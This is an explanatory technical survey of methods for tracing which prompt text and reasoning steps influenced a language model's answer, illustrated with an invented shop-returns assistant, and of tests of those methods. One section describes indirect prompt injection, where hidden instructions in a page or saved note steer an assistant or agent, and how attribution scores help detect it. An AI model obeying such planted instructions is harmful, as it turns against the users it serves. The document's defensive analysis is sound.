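Removing the suggestion and having the model answer once more is a much better test than any of these reports. Zhou and colleagues found that a single such answer matched their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this is somewhat optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to determine each label. But an analyst can't remove some inputs without changing the task. For instance, removing a tool result from the middle of an agent's work may change every later step.

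A self-report adds a line to an answer the model is already writing, and anyone can read it. The shop's customer can't run an ablation, but if the line names the returns policy, she can ask the shop whether the policy is current. The report is less reliable if she asks later where "30 days" came from, because the software may have dropped the pages from the prompt by then, and the model would have to guess.

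A self-report can suggest to the staff what to remove first, but how much it should count depends on the model's error rates. Suppose that they initially give a page a 50 percent chance of having influenced the answer, and that the rates for user suggestions also apply to pages. If GPT-5 names the page, the probability rises to 84 percent, which makes the page a good lead. If GPT-5 doesn't name it, the probability falls only to 46 percent. With GPT-5 mini the two figures are 52 and 45 percent, so its report is of little use. With Qwen3-8B after CREDIT they are 87 and 26 percent, which would help the staff decide what to test but wouldn't justify leaving an unnamed page out of the ablation.

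## Tracing influence through long answers, reasoning and agent runs

Suppose a model reads a passage about a man born in 1990 and writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this as a case where their method, ContextCite, can fail. ContextCite will probably attribute the first sentence to the passage, but it may find no source for the second, even though the passage influenced the age indirectly, through the first sentence. When the second sentence is re-scored without the passage, the text before it still includes "He was born in 1990", so the model can work out the age from that.

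This gap, which comes from holding the prefix fixed, didn't matter for a one-sentence answer about returns. But suppose the prompt had also included the customer's order record, and the assistant had written three sentences:

1. You can return the shoes within 30 days.
2. They arrived on 1 March.
3. Your last day to return them is 31 March.

The correct last day is 15 March, so the third sentence is the one that costs the customer money. But if the first two sentences are kept, removing pages A and B would hardly change the probability of "31 March".

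### From the answer back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that adds the indirect influence:

1. Score each generated sentence against every prompt sentence and every earlier generated sentence. Any existing method will do, such as ablation or integrated gradients.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1.
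3. For the sentence in question, multiply the scores along each path that leads back to the prompt, then add up the paths.

The table gives invented scores for the longer returns answer after step 2. Pages A and B count as one source.

| Generated sentence | Pages A and B | Order record | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (30 days) | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 2 (arrived on 1 March) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
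| 3 (last day 31 March) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Three paths lead from pages A and B to sentence 3:

- directly: 0.1
- through sentence 1: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
- through sentence 1 and then sentence 2: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054

The pages' total is 0.604, and the order record's is 0.396. Their direct scores are 0.1 each, so with those alone the staff would have had no reason to look at the pages first.

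For a long answer, software does this with matrices. If A holds the scores from step 2, the total influence is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The terms eventually become zero because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones. Walker and Ewetz also give a shorter formula that, taken literally, leaves out paths through two or more earlier sentences. In this example, its totals would add up to 0.94 instead of 1, so the matrix version is the one to use.

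Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than the direct scores in all 120 comparisons, which covered three datasets and two versions of the measure. The average improvement was 11 to 16 percent, but individual gains ranged from almost nothing to over 30 percent. In a separate test, they added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and checked whether the scores covered the sentences the model needed. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. The irrelevant sentences were just the words "Unrelated sentence", so a real prompt would be a harder test.

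Dividing by the sum in step 2 hides how large each effect was. If the model wrote "30 days" from knowledge in its weights, and removing the pages lowered the phrase's log-probability by only 0.02, the pages would still get a score of 1 as long as no other source had any effect. An analyst should therefore keep the original scores and check their size. Setting negative scores to zero also discards any text that made a sentence less likely. Walker and Ewetz accept this because multiplying negative scores along paths made the totals unstable.

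The staff can check the total influence of pages A and B by removing them and regenerating the whole answer, say 20 times. If "31 March" disappears, the pages drove it, though the test doesn't show by which path.

### Which reasoning steps matter

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before its answer. A step in this text can change the final answer even if it misrepresents the model's reasons, and an analyst can measure that change.

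In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested how each sentence in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions affected its final answer. They used one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult maths problems. For every sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers. They ignored continuations that began by restating the removed sentence in other words, since these give little evidence of what happens without it.

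In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five hexadecimal digits with four binary digits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In sentence 13, the model began converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that ended in the right answer rose sharply.

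An older test interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This test misses the influence of sentence 13, because that sentence only proposes the calculation and the model has not yet done it. Across the 20 solutions, the older test gave the highest scores to calculations, while resampling gave the highest scores to sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. An analyst trying to find where a solution went wrong should therefore check the plan as well as the arithmetic.

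Resampling takes a lot of compute. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so fully analyzing one takes about 14,400 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that a later sentence may have several sufficient causes, in which case removing only one has little effect, as with pages A and B. A removed idea can also return later in the reasoning, so *Thought Branches* (2025) resamples repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is.

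AttriCoT (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026, *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*) takes less compute because it re-scores the existing text instead of generating more. It removes each sentence of the question and each reasoning step once, and records how the log-probability of every later step changes. A linear model then turns these changes into scores. A 10-sentence question with a 144-sentence solution takes 154 runs, plus one for the complete text.

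To compare methods, the researchers removed the highest-scoring earlier steps, up to 20 percent of them, and measured how far the log-probability of a later step fell. Higher numbers in the table are better. The problems come from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. "DS" marks models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
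| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Blocking attention to one sentence at a time (from *Thought Anchors*) | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking a model to rank the steps, best version | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |

AttriCoT also did best in nearly every comparison on four other datasets. Part of its lead over blocking attention comes from the test itself, because AttriCoT's scores estimate the same quantity that the test measures, while blocking attention measures changes in the model's whole set of next-word probabilities. The large gap between AttriCoT and the last row is harder to attribute to the test, and it fits the poor record of self-reports.

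The method of Wei and colleagues, like any re-scoring, explains why the model wrote a particular step given the preceding steps. Only resampling shows that the model would have taken another route without sentence 13. Neither method can be used on the logged returns answer because the provider exposed no reasoning.

### Following influence across an agent's calls

An agent calls the model many times, and each call has its own context. Suppose the shop's assistant can also save notes and pay refunds. The table shows an invented run.

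| Call | Date | What the model received | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | Question, pages A, B and C | A saved note: "Return period: 30 days" |
| 2 | 9 March | The note, the order record | A message: "Your last day is 31 March" |
| 3 | 30 March | The message, a refund request | A refund, 15 days too late |

Scoring the inputs of call 3 would identify the message from call 2, and scoring the inputs of call 2 would identify the note. The analyst would reach pages A and B only by scoring the inputs of call 1. No method applied to call 3 alone can find those pages, because they were never in its context.

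The analyst needs a record of where each piece of text in a prompt came from to follow this path. The note in call 2 needs an identifier that leads back to call 1, and the log should hold the note's text as the model received it, as with retrieved pages. A summary also needs an identifier and a logged copy of its text, and it should be analysed as an output of the call that wrote it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) store much of this information. They log each step's number, the component that acted, its complete input, its output and any exchange with a tool. These fields show what each step received, but the analyst may still have to match a passage in one step's input to the earlier output it came from.

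Scoring every input to every call takes many more model runs as an agent run gets longer. Suppose each call adds one message and one tool result to the context of the next. Leave-one-out then takes 1 model run for the first call, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and so on, so the total is the square of the number of calls. An agent run of 50 calls takes 2,500 model runs, and one of 100 calls takes 10,000, with longer prompts as well.

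The analyst can reduce this in two ways. She can work backwards from the disputed output and score only the calls on the path to it, as in the refund example. Or, if the context only grows, she can remove each source once from the complete transcript and re-score everything after it, as AttriCoT does. The second method takes about 100 runs for 50 calls, but it stops working once the software clears old tool results or replaces them with a summary, because the calls then no longer share one transcript.

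Both re-score what the agent did. To find out what it would have done instead, she has to replay the rest of the run. The replay needs a copy of the shop's systems as they were, so that it doesn't pay a second refund.

### Finding an injected instruction

An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or document that an assistant will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. If the instruction makes the assistant do something strange, it should have a high attribution score.

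Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with ContextCite on successful attacks against two small models. The injected text was the highest-scoring source more than 95 percent of the time, but the exact rate is uncertain because some of the test sets were very small, with 20 hand-written examples in one and 22 in another. In one failure, the planted text added a single wrong detail to an ordinary answer, and genuine sentences from the article scored higher, though the planted text was still in the top three. An analyst can reduce this problem by tracing the sources of only the suspicious words instead of the whole answer.

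A high score doesn't show that a text is malicious, since the top source is usually just the relevant page. In one test, a model refused to summarise an article containing planted text, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a genuine sentence about a protester's death. The model refused even without the planted text, so the result only looked like an error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore propose that a person read the top few sources. To reduce the number of extra model runs, a company might use ContextCite only after an unusual action, such as a payment nobody requested.

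Agents make the search longer. TracLLM, described earlier, can search a single long context, but an agent may copy an injected instruction into a note and act on it many calls later. The analyst would then find the note first and have to trace it back to the document an attacker altered. If she deletes only the note, the agent may read the document again.

### Locating the step that went wrong

In a run of 50 calls, staff may not know which step to check first. Failure attribution is the attempt to find the step that caused a run to fail, usually by giving the log to a language model. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes three ways to do this. The model can read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it finds a mistake, or decide which half contains the mistake and repeat the process on that half.

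Chen and colleagues tested these and two other methods on 220 failed runs from three agent systems. In each run, human experts had marked the component responsible for the failure and the decisive step. The table shows how often each method identified the component and the step when given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Component | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62% | 28% |
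| Step by step | 61% | 17% |
| Repeated halving | 39% | 13% |
| An agent that searches the log | 66% | 30% |
| The same agent, able to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

Even the best method picked the wrong step two times out of three. Re-running the system helped in only six more of the 220 runs. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The experts also disagreed at first in some cases, more often about the step than about the component.

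The content of the log mattered more. Without the inputs to each step and the description of the system, the searching agent's accuracy fell from 30 to 17 percent for the step and from 66 to 54 percent for the component. A log of outputs alone would show the promise of 31 March in call 2's output but not the wrong note in its input.

Several steps may look wrong when most of them only repeat an earlier error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, a method that links each step that produced a piece of information to the steps that used it. EMFA follows these links backwards from the final failure, then forwards to mark where an error began, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then judges which of at most four remaining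 candidate steps would have saved the run if corrected. On the two parts of an existing benchmark, EMFA found the right step 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points more often than the best earlier method. It never replays the run to test the model's judgement, and the labels it is scored against are also expert judgements.

Researchers also disagree about which step counts as the cause. Liao and colleagues choose the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success, which in the refund example is the note in call 1. Chen and colleagues choose the point where failure became inevitable, so if the shop had a second agent whose job was to check return periods before each refund, they would blame that agent for missing the error. *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents and steps to be at fault in the same run.

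Both answers are useful to the shop, because it can correct the pages and repair the check. The staff can test the first answer by changing the saved note to "14 days" and replaying calls 2 and 3 in a copy of the system. If the assistant then refuses the refund, the note was decisive, and they can remove pages A and B from call 1 to find out whether the pages produced the note.

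## How to test whether an attribution is right

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and the linear fit gave pages A and B different scores, and the staff have no correct scores to check them against. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) points out that nobody generally knows the correct explanation of a model's output, so every test needs a substitute. Tests usually use the effect that changing the input has on the output. Scores are faithful to the degree that they match those effects.

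*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* splits faithfulness into two conditions. "Agreement" means the scores predict the effect of a change to the input. "Validity" means the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. Most tests measure agreement, and the main objection to them is that they don't check validity.

### Removing the highest-scoring sources

The simplest test removes the k sources with the highest scores:

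top-k log-probability drop = log p(R | C) − log p(R | C without the top k sources)

A larger drop after removing the k top-ranked sources means that the method found more influential sources. If a method ranks pages A, B and C in that order, the drop is 0.05 after removing A and 2.25 after removing both A and B. Someone who tested only k = 1 would conclude that the method had found nothing important. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore used k = 1, 3 and 5.

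The test ignores the size of the scores and the order of sources below the cut-off. At k = 1 it is also biased toward leave-one-out, which ranks sources by exactly this drop and so always gets the best possible result.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which a 2020 benchmark called ERASER made standard, use probabilities instead:

comprehensiveness = p(R | C) − p(R | C without the top sources)

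sufficiency = p(R | C) − p(R | only the top sources)

Good scores give high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. Both measures depend on how many sources the analyst counts as "top". With page A as the only top source, both are 0.05, so page A hardly matters by comprehensiveness but is almost enough for the whole answer by sufficiency. With pages A and B together, comprehensiveness rises to 0.85 and sufficiency falls to 0.

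A deletion curve avoids this choice. The analyst removes the sources from the highest score to the lowest and records the probability of the answer before the first removal and after each one. The earlier the probability falls, the smaller the area under the curve and the better the ranking. Removing the sources in the order A, B, C gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.10, while A, C, B gives 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10, so the first ranking is better. An insertion curve starts without any sources and adds them in the same order, so a larger area is better.

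Removing an input during the test can change the scores of the inputs that remain. Leave-one-out gives page B a score of 0.05 while page A is in the prompt, but 2.20 once page A is removed. Madsen and colleagues therefore recalculate the scores after each removal. With that change, even leave-one-out would find both pages.

### Predicting the effect of random ablations

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers all the sources, not just the top ones. The analyst removes random sets of sources and re-scores the answer each time. For each ablation, she also adds up the attribution scores of the sources that remain, which gives the predicted effect. Then

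LDS = ρ(measured probabilities, predicted effects)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the predictions put the ablations in the right order, and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

In the returns example, the linear fit, leave-one-out and Shapley values all get a perfect score of 1 on the eight combinations of pages, although the linear fit's predicted probabilities are wrong (for example, 0.78 instead of 0.90 with only one returns page). The table shows the drops in log-probability that each method implies.

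| Method | LDS | Drop without page A | Drop without pages A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| Linear fit on logits | 1 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| Measured | – | 0.05 | 2.25 |

No method gets both drops right, and the LDS can't show this because it depends only on order. The Shapley values exaggerate the effect of removing page A alone, but a completeness check wouldn't reveal this either, because the values still add up correctly.

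The analyst can also test the size of each predicted change by comparing it with the measured one. The agreement condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires the two to differ by no more than a tolerance she sets in advance. All three methods fail in this example with a tolerance of 0.5.

The LDS does fall, to 0.82, when only prompts with both pages make "30 days" likely, because the summed scores still rank prompts with one page above prompts with none. But when ten pages repeat the same claim, the LDS has the same weakness as ContextCite, because both rely on random ablations.

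Which method looks best can depend on the test. Trinh and colleagues found that ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS) on two question-answering datasets, while removing the top source identified by AttriBoT, the fast version of leave-one-out, caused the largest drop.

### Comparison with random rankings

Removing almost any text from a prompt changes the answer's probability somewhat, so a large drop means little until the analyst knows what a random choice would have done. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compare the words that a method selects with 50 random sets of the same size. They keep only the selected words, measure how much of the original prediction survives, and do the same for every random set. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method beats. The p-value, which estimates how often chance alone would do as well, is

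p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random sets)

In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and the method selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". If these two words beat 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92 percent and p is 5/51, or about 0.10. That result is suggestive for one sentence but not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

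Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven models and four English datasets. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the scores did worse than random when the researchers deleted all but the highest-scoring words. Most of the 18 used gradient scores, which often favoured words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Some were only just below the 50 percent expected by chance, so they are more accurately described as no better than random.

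They also applied both their test and ERASER's comprehensiveness to written reasoning, in 120 combinations of model, task and measure. The results differed in 53 combinations, and in 49 of those only ERASER's was positive. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model classifying film reviews, comprehensiveness was high, at 0.86, but the selected steps beat only 20 percent of the random ones.

Agreement with human judgement can't replace this comparison. On three models, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between a method's win rate and its overlap with the words people marked as important.

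The comparison needs more than a few sources. With three pages, a random ranking puts A and B on top a third of the time, so ranking them correctly once is only weak evidence that the method works. The staff would have to score individual sentences instead of pages, or repeat the test on many logged answers.

### Planted causes and random weights

An analyst can test an attribution method by creating a case where she knows which input drove the output. Madsen and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers added artificial shortcuts to real training data, so that a model learned to rely on a particular clue, and then checked which attribution methods found that clue. The results depended on both the model and the task, so a method that passes on one model or task may fail on another.

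Planting a cause in the prompt is easier because it needs no training. The prompt injections described earlier, which ContextCite usually ranked first, are one example. The analyst must first confirm that the planted text changed the answer, or she will fault the method for missing text that had no effect. A single planted sentence is also an easy test, and a method that finds it every time can still miss a claim that appears on two pages.

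In 2018, researchers tested attribution methods by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers and calculating the attributions again. Some methods produced nearly the same picture as before, so their scores can't have depended much on what the model had learned. Passing this check is weak evidence that a method's attributions are right. Leave-one-out would pass because its scores come directly from the model's output, yet it scores pages A and B near zero.

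### Text unlike anything in training

Most of these tests delete text. If deleting "gorgeous" leaves a broken sentence, the prediction could change because the sentence is broken rather than because the word's information is missing. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution.

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how often replacing words produces out-of-distribution text. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small open model, one further trained to classify film reviews and the other trained only to follow general instructions. They replaced the 10 to 50 percent of words with the highest attribution scores, and counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99 percent of the original sentences. The ranges in the table cover three attribution methods.

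| Change to the important words | Model trained on the task | General instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0–2% | 20–81% |
| Replace them with a mask token | 0–1% | 93–99% |
| Block attention to them | 0% | 63–81% |
| Have another model rewrite them | 0–2% | 1–11% |

The objection matters here because the general model is more like the shop's assistant. It matters less when removing whole pages than when removing words, because a prompt with two retrieved pages instead of three is still an ordinary prompt, unless another part of it refers to the missing page.

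One response is to disturb the input less abruptly. The protocol that Huang and Chan used for Grad-ELLM builds on earlier "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The software keeps or removes each word at random, with a probability that depends on its score, instead of removing all the top words. It then measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change, as a fraction of the change when it removes everything.

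The original soft tests compare methods unfairly because a method's average score determines how many words are kept. In the sufficiency test, a method whose scores average 0.7 keeps about 70 percent of the words, while one whose scores average 0.3 keeps only about 30 percent and looks worse for that reason alone. Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that their average reaches a target. For instance, squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.5 gives 0.81 and 0.25, which lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.53. They repeat the test for a range of targets. This makes the comparison fairer but only partly answers the objection, because the software still removes a word by setting its whole embedding to zero, which the model never saw in training.

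Another approach is to replace the text with something plausible. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh train a second model as an editor. They hide the 10 percent of words with the highest scores and have the editor try to change the classification by filling the gaps. If the classification doesn't change, they hide another 10 percent, up to half the text. The attribution is better if the classification changes after fewer words are replaced.

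The attribution methods ranked in a similar order with three different editors. Their order on the general model varied considerably with deletion, masking or blocked attention, which suggests that the damage to the text influenced the results. The absolute results were modest. On film reviews, the editor succeeded after editing about 41 percent of the words when guided by scores from erasing words, compared with about 45 percent for random scores. On news articles, no method consistently beat random scores. Integrated gradients did little better than random throughout, but the researchers calculated them with only five steps, which may be too few. The test also depends on the editor's skill, and the researchers have tried it only on classification.

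Basu and Chakraborty use a method that needs less computation, replacing the deleted words with words from other examples. Switching from deletion to replacement changed whether attention scores passed their threshold in 5 of 28 combinations. For Llama-3.2 on a dataset of logical inferences, the win rate was 86 percent with deletion and 43 percent with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, it was 77 percent with both, so the evidence for Qwen is much stronger. Replacement doesn't keep the input natural either, since it produces strings such as "gorgeous a seductive an". Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the difference between them as uncertainty. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), which tests measures for written explanations, recommends paraphrases and similar edits that keep the input natural.

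For the shop, correcting both pages to 14 days instead of deleting them keeps the text natural.

A third reply is to train the model on incomplete text. Researchers had earlier retrained a model after removing the supposedly important words, but this takes a lot of computation and tests a different model from the one in use. Madsen and colleagues instead mask tokens during the model's original task training. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. They then use a statistical test to check for signs that masked inputs still differ from the data the model was trained on. On 16 classification datasets, attribution methods that mask words became consistently more faithful, and so did some gradient methods.

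Steerling-8B applies the same idea from the start of training. Neither approach helps explain an answer from a model already in use.

### How often methods disagree

Different methods often rank the same inputs differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

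Some of this disagreement comes from biases in the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested classifiers on artificial sequences of full stops and commas, where no position should matter more than another. Simple gradients still tended to rank the first token highest, while integrated gradients showed a different pattern. An analyst can run a similar check by moving page A to the end of the prompt and seeing whether any change in its score matches the change in its effect on the output.

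Other disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. Page A's leave-one-out score of 0.05 and its Shapley value of 1.13, for example, are both correct by their own definitions. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, so better software won't remove all disagreement. Before concluding that two methods conflict, the analyst should check that both explain the same output, using the same sources and baseline.

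The ranking of attribution methods can also depend on the baseline, the value that replaces a removed input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a finding that the order of six methods on deletion and insertion tests changed with the baseline used.

Agreement between similar methods is weak evidence that an attribution is right, because they can share a mistake. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which scored a model's internal features instead of its input, two gradient methods correlated strongly with each other but only moderately with Shapley-based scores. Even gradient times input and leave-one-out, which work quite differently, both give page A 0.05 in the returns example. A second method is most informative if it handles repeated sources differently from the first.

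### A procedure for the staff

The staff have already measured all eight combinations of whole pages, so they have nothing left to predict there. Suppose they now want to know which sentences mattered. They divide the three pages into 60 sentences and score them with ContextCite, using 32 ablations. They can test the scores in five steps:

1. **Hold out ablations.** They re-score the answer under 20 new random ablations and compare the predictions with the results, in both order and size. They also remove every sentence that mentions 30 days at once, because random ablations may never do so.
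2. **Compare with random.** They remove the five highest-scoring sentences, then 50 random sets of five. If at most one random set lowers the log-probability as much, p is no higher than 0.04.
3. **Use a second method.** They put each sentence into the prompt alone, which can reveal repeated claims, and check whether the same sentences come out on top. The exact numbers needn't match.
4. **Use a second baseline.** They repeat the 32 ablations, but replace the missing sentences with others of similar length from unrelated help pages. If the top sentences change, they report both lists.
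5. **Plant a known cause.** They add "Kestrel card holders have 47 days to return an order" to page C and ask how long a card holder has. If the model answers "47 days" and stops doing so when they remove the sentence, ContextCite should rank it first. They then put the sentence on two pages and test whether ContextCite finds both copies.

If the scores fail a step, the staff can still report the drops they measured directly, such as the 2.25 for pages A and B.

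The full procedure takes about 230 re-scorings. If the provider returns only text, the staff would need more than 4,600 answers, at 20 for each version. They could then run only the random comparison with 19 random sets, which takes 400 answers and can still reach a p-value of 0.05.

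## What attribution scores cannot show

Even scores that pass all of these tests may not show the staff where "30 days" came from. Suppose many shops in the model's training data had a 30-day policy, so the model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.90 without any returns page and 0.95 with pages A and B. Removing both pages then lowers the log-probability by only 0.05. Page C, which covers shipping, scores 0. Someone who saw only these scores might dismiss all three pages as irrelevant, although pages A and B contain the wrong figure.

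### When the model already knows the answer

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect all the scores to be low when a model recalls an answer, but low scores don't prove that it did. A page could also score low because it is irrelevant or because another page repeats it.

Removing pages A and B together rules out repetition between them and shows that the model can produce "30 days" without them. It doesn't show whether the model took the figure from page A when that page was present. The same figure remains in the weights, and the staff have no simple way to remove it.

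Investigators could change both pages from 30 days to 47 and see whether the answer changes too. If it does, the model follows the pages when they contradict what it learned in training. But Brink and colleagues object that such tests confuse where an answer came from with how a model resolves conflicts. A model that copies "47" from a page may still have recalled "30" from training when the pages and its training agreed.

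The staff don't need to settle this to make the repair, because deleting the pages wouldn't be enough either way. The ambiguity is more harmful in software that uses scores to decide which text to keep. Trinh and colleagues give the example of documentation for pandas, a data-analysis library, which correctly states that df.append() works in version 1.x. If the model can state this without the passage, the passage may get a low score, and the software may discard text that a programmer needs to check the answer.

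### What happens when a model learns its context

In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues studied this problem by training models on some of the material that later appeared in their prompts. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six relevant passages. Three passages came from a collection used in training, and three came from a collection held out of it. The researchers used GPT-4o to join the six passages into one document and recorded the source of each.

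The training raised the share of questions the models answered correctly without any passages, from 42.2 to 76.6 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8 to 96.8 percent for Qwen3-8B.

The researchers then compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after training. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM remove text and measure the change in log-probability. TokenShapley compares the model's hidden states for the answer with those for the context. In the table, a score of 1 means the two rankings were identical. The score gives the most weight to agreement at the top of the ranking.

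| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.33 on this measure, so some of the rankings had almost nothing in common. But any further training might reorder the passages somewhat. Comparing against a model trained on unrelated text would show how much of the change came from learning this material.

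Whether the change is a fault depends on what the scores are for. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that supports the answer should keep its rank after the model has learned its content. But if a score is meant to measure the effect of removing the passage, it should fall once the model no longer needs the passage. On either view, a score is specific to a context and a model, so the staff can't apply old scores to a newer version.

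The second test was whether the scores could show which passages came from the training material. The methods don't label passages, so the researchers added rules for turning scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, a passage with at least an equal share of the total score counted as information from the context, and any other passage as knowledge from the weights. Guessing would be right half the time, and the best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B. Moving the threshold didn't help.

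This test was hard because it used only questions that the trained model could answer without any passages and the original model couldn't. The trained model didn't need either kind of passage, so removing one would probably have little effect, whatever its source. The result is good evidence that these scores can't separate the two sources when the model can answer without the passages. It is weaker evidence about questions that the model can answer only with them.

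The usual tests of attribution methods don't expose this weakness, because they also remove text and measure probabilities. Methods score better on tests that resemble them, which probably explains why AttriBoT and ContextCite each came first on a different test in the previous section. When Trinh and colleagues checked whether the top passages were necessary and sufficient for a correct answer, TracLLM did best on average. Giving Qwen3-32B only the three passages TracLLM ranked highest restored all the accuracy that the full context had added, but removing them from the context eliminated only 44 percent of that gain.

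Extra training also only approximates how a model learns during its original training. Trinh and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and made three passes through one specialised collection of texts. A model's knowledge of return policies comes from examples scattered among much other text, and may affect the answer differently. They used extra training because they couldn't control or inspect the original training data of public models, and they recommend testing other training methods and settings.

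A model's internal states may contain information that attribution scores miss. Brink and colleagues checked which names from Wikipedia a model could recall. They removed the known names from passages, so the model had to recall them, and left the unknown ones in, so it had to take them from the text. A classifier trained on the hidden states distinguished the two cases with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain only part of the result.

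However, Brink and colleagues designed each example so that only one source was available. In the shop's case, the pages and the weights both give 30 days. The classifier would still return an answer, but its high score doesn't show that it would be right when both sources are available.

### The impossibility theorem

Even without in-weight knowledge, a score may not reveal how the model would respond to a different input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods and models that meet three conditions:

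- The method is complete, so its attributions add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline.
- The method is linear, so if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich, meaning flexible enough to include models that behave very differently near the same input. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

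Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues show that using any such method's scores to infer a model's behaviour works no better than random guessing for some models.

Two models, each with a single input, show why. Model 1 returns the input unchanged. Model 2's output rises three times as fast as the input until the input reaches 0.5, then falls. The real input is 1 and the baseline is 0.

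| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 (real input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

A complete method must give the input an attribution of 1 in both models, because both outputs rise from 0 to 1. Raising the input slightly from 1 increases the output of Model 1 but lowers that of Model 2. Interpreting a positive score as "more of this input means more output" would therefore be right for Model 1 and wrong for Model 2. No other interpretation could tell the models apart, because their scores are the same. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up the effects of several inputs, because the analyst can treat each input separately.

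The theorem shows that scores can fail for some models in the class, but not how often they fail for the language models people use. It also doesn't cover leave-one-out, which isn't complete. But leave-one-out and every other method that only removes pages have a similar gap. The table illustrates it with the probability of "30 days" for two invented versions of the shop's assistant.

| Returns pages in the prompt | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 |
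|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Only A, or only B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A and B, both corrected to 14 days | 0.02 | 0.60 |

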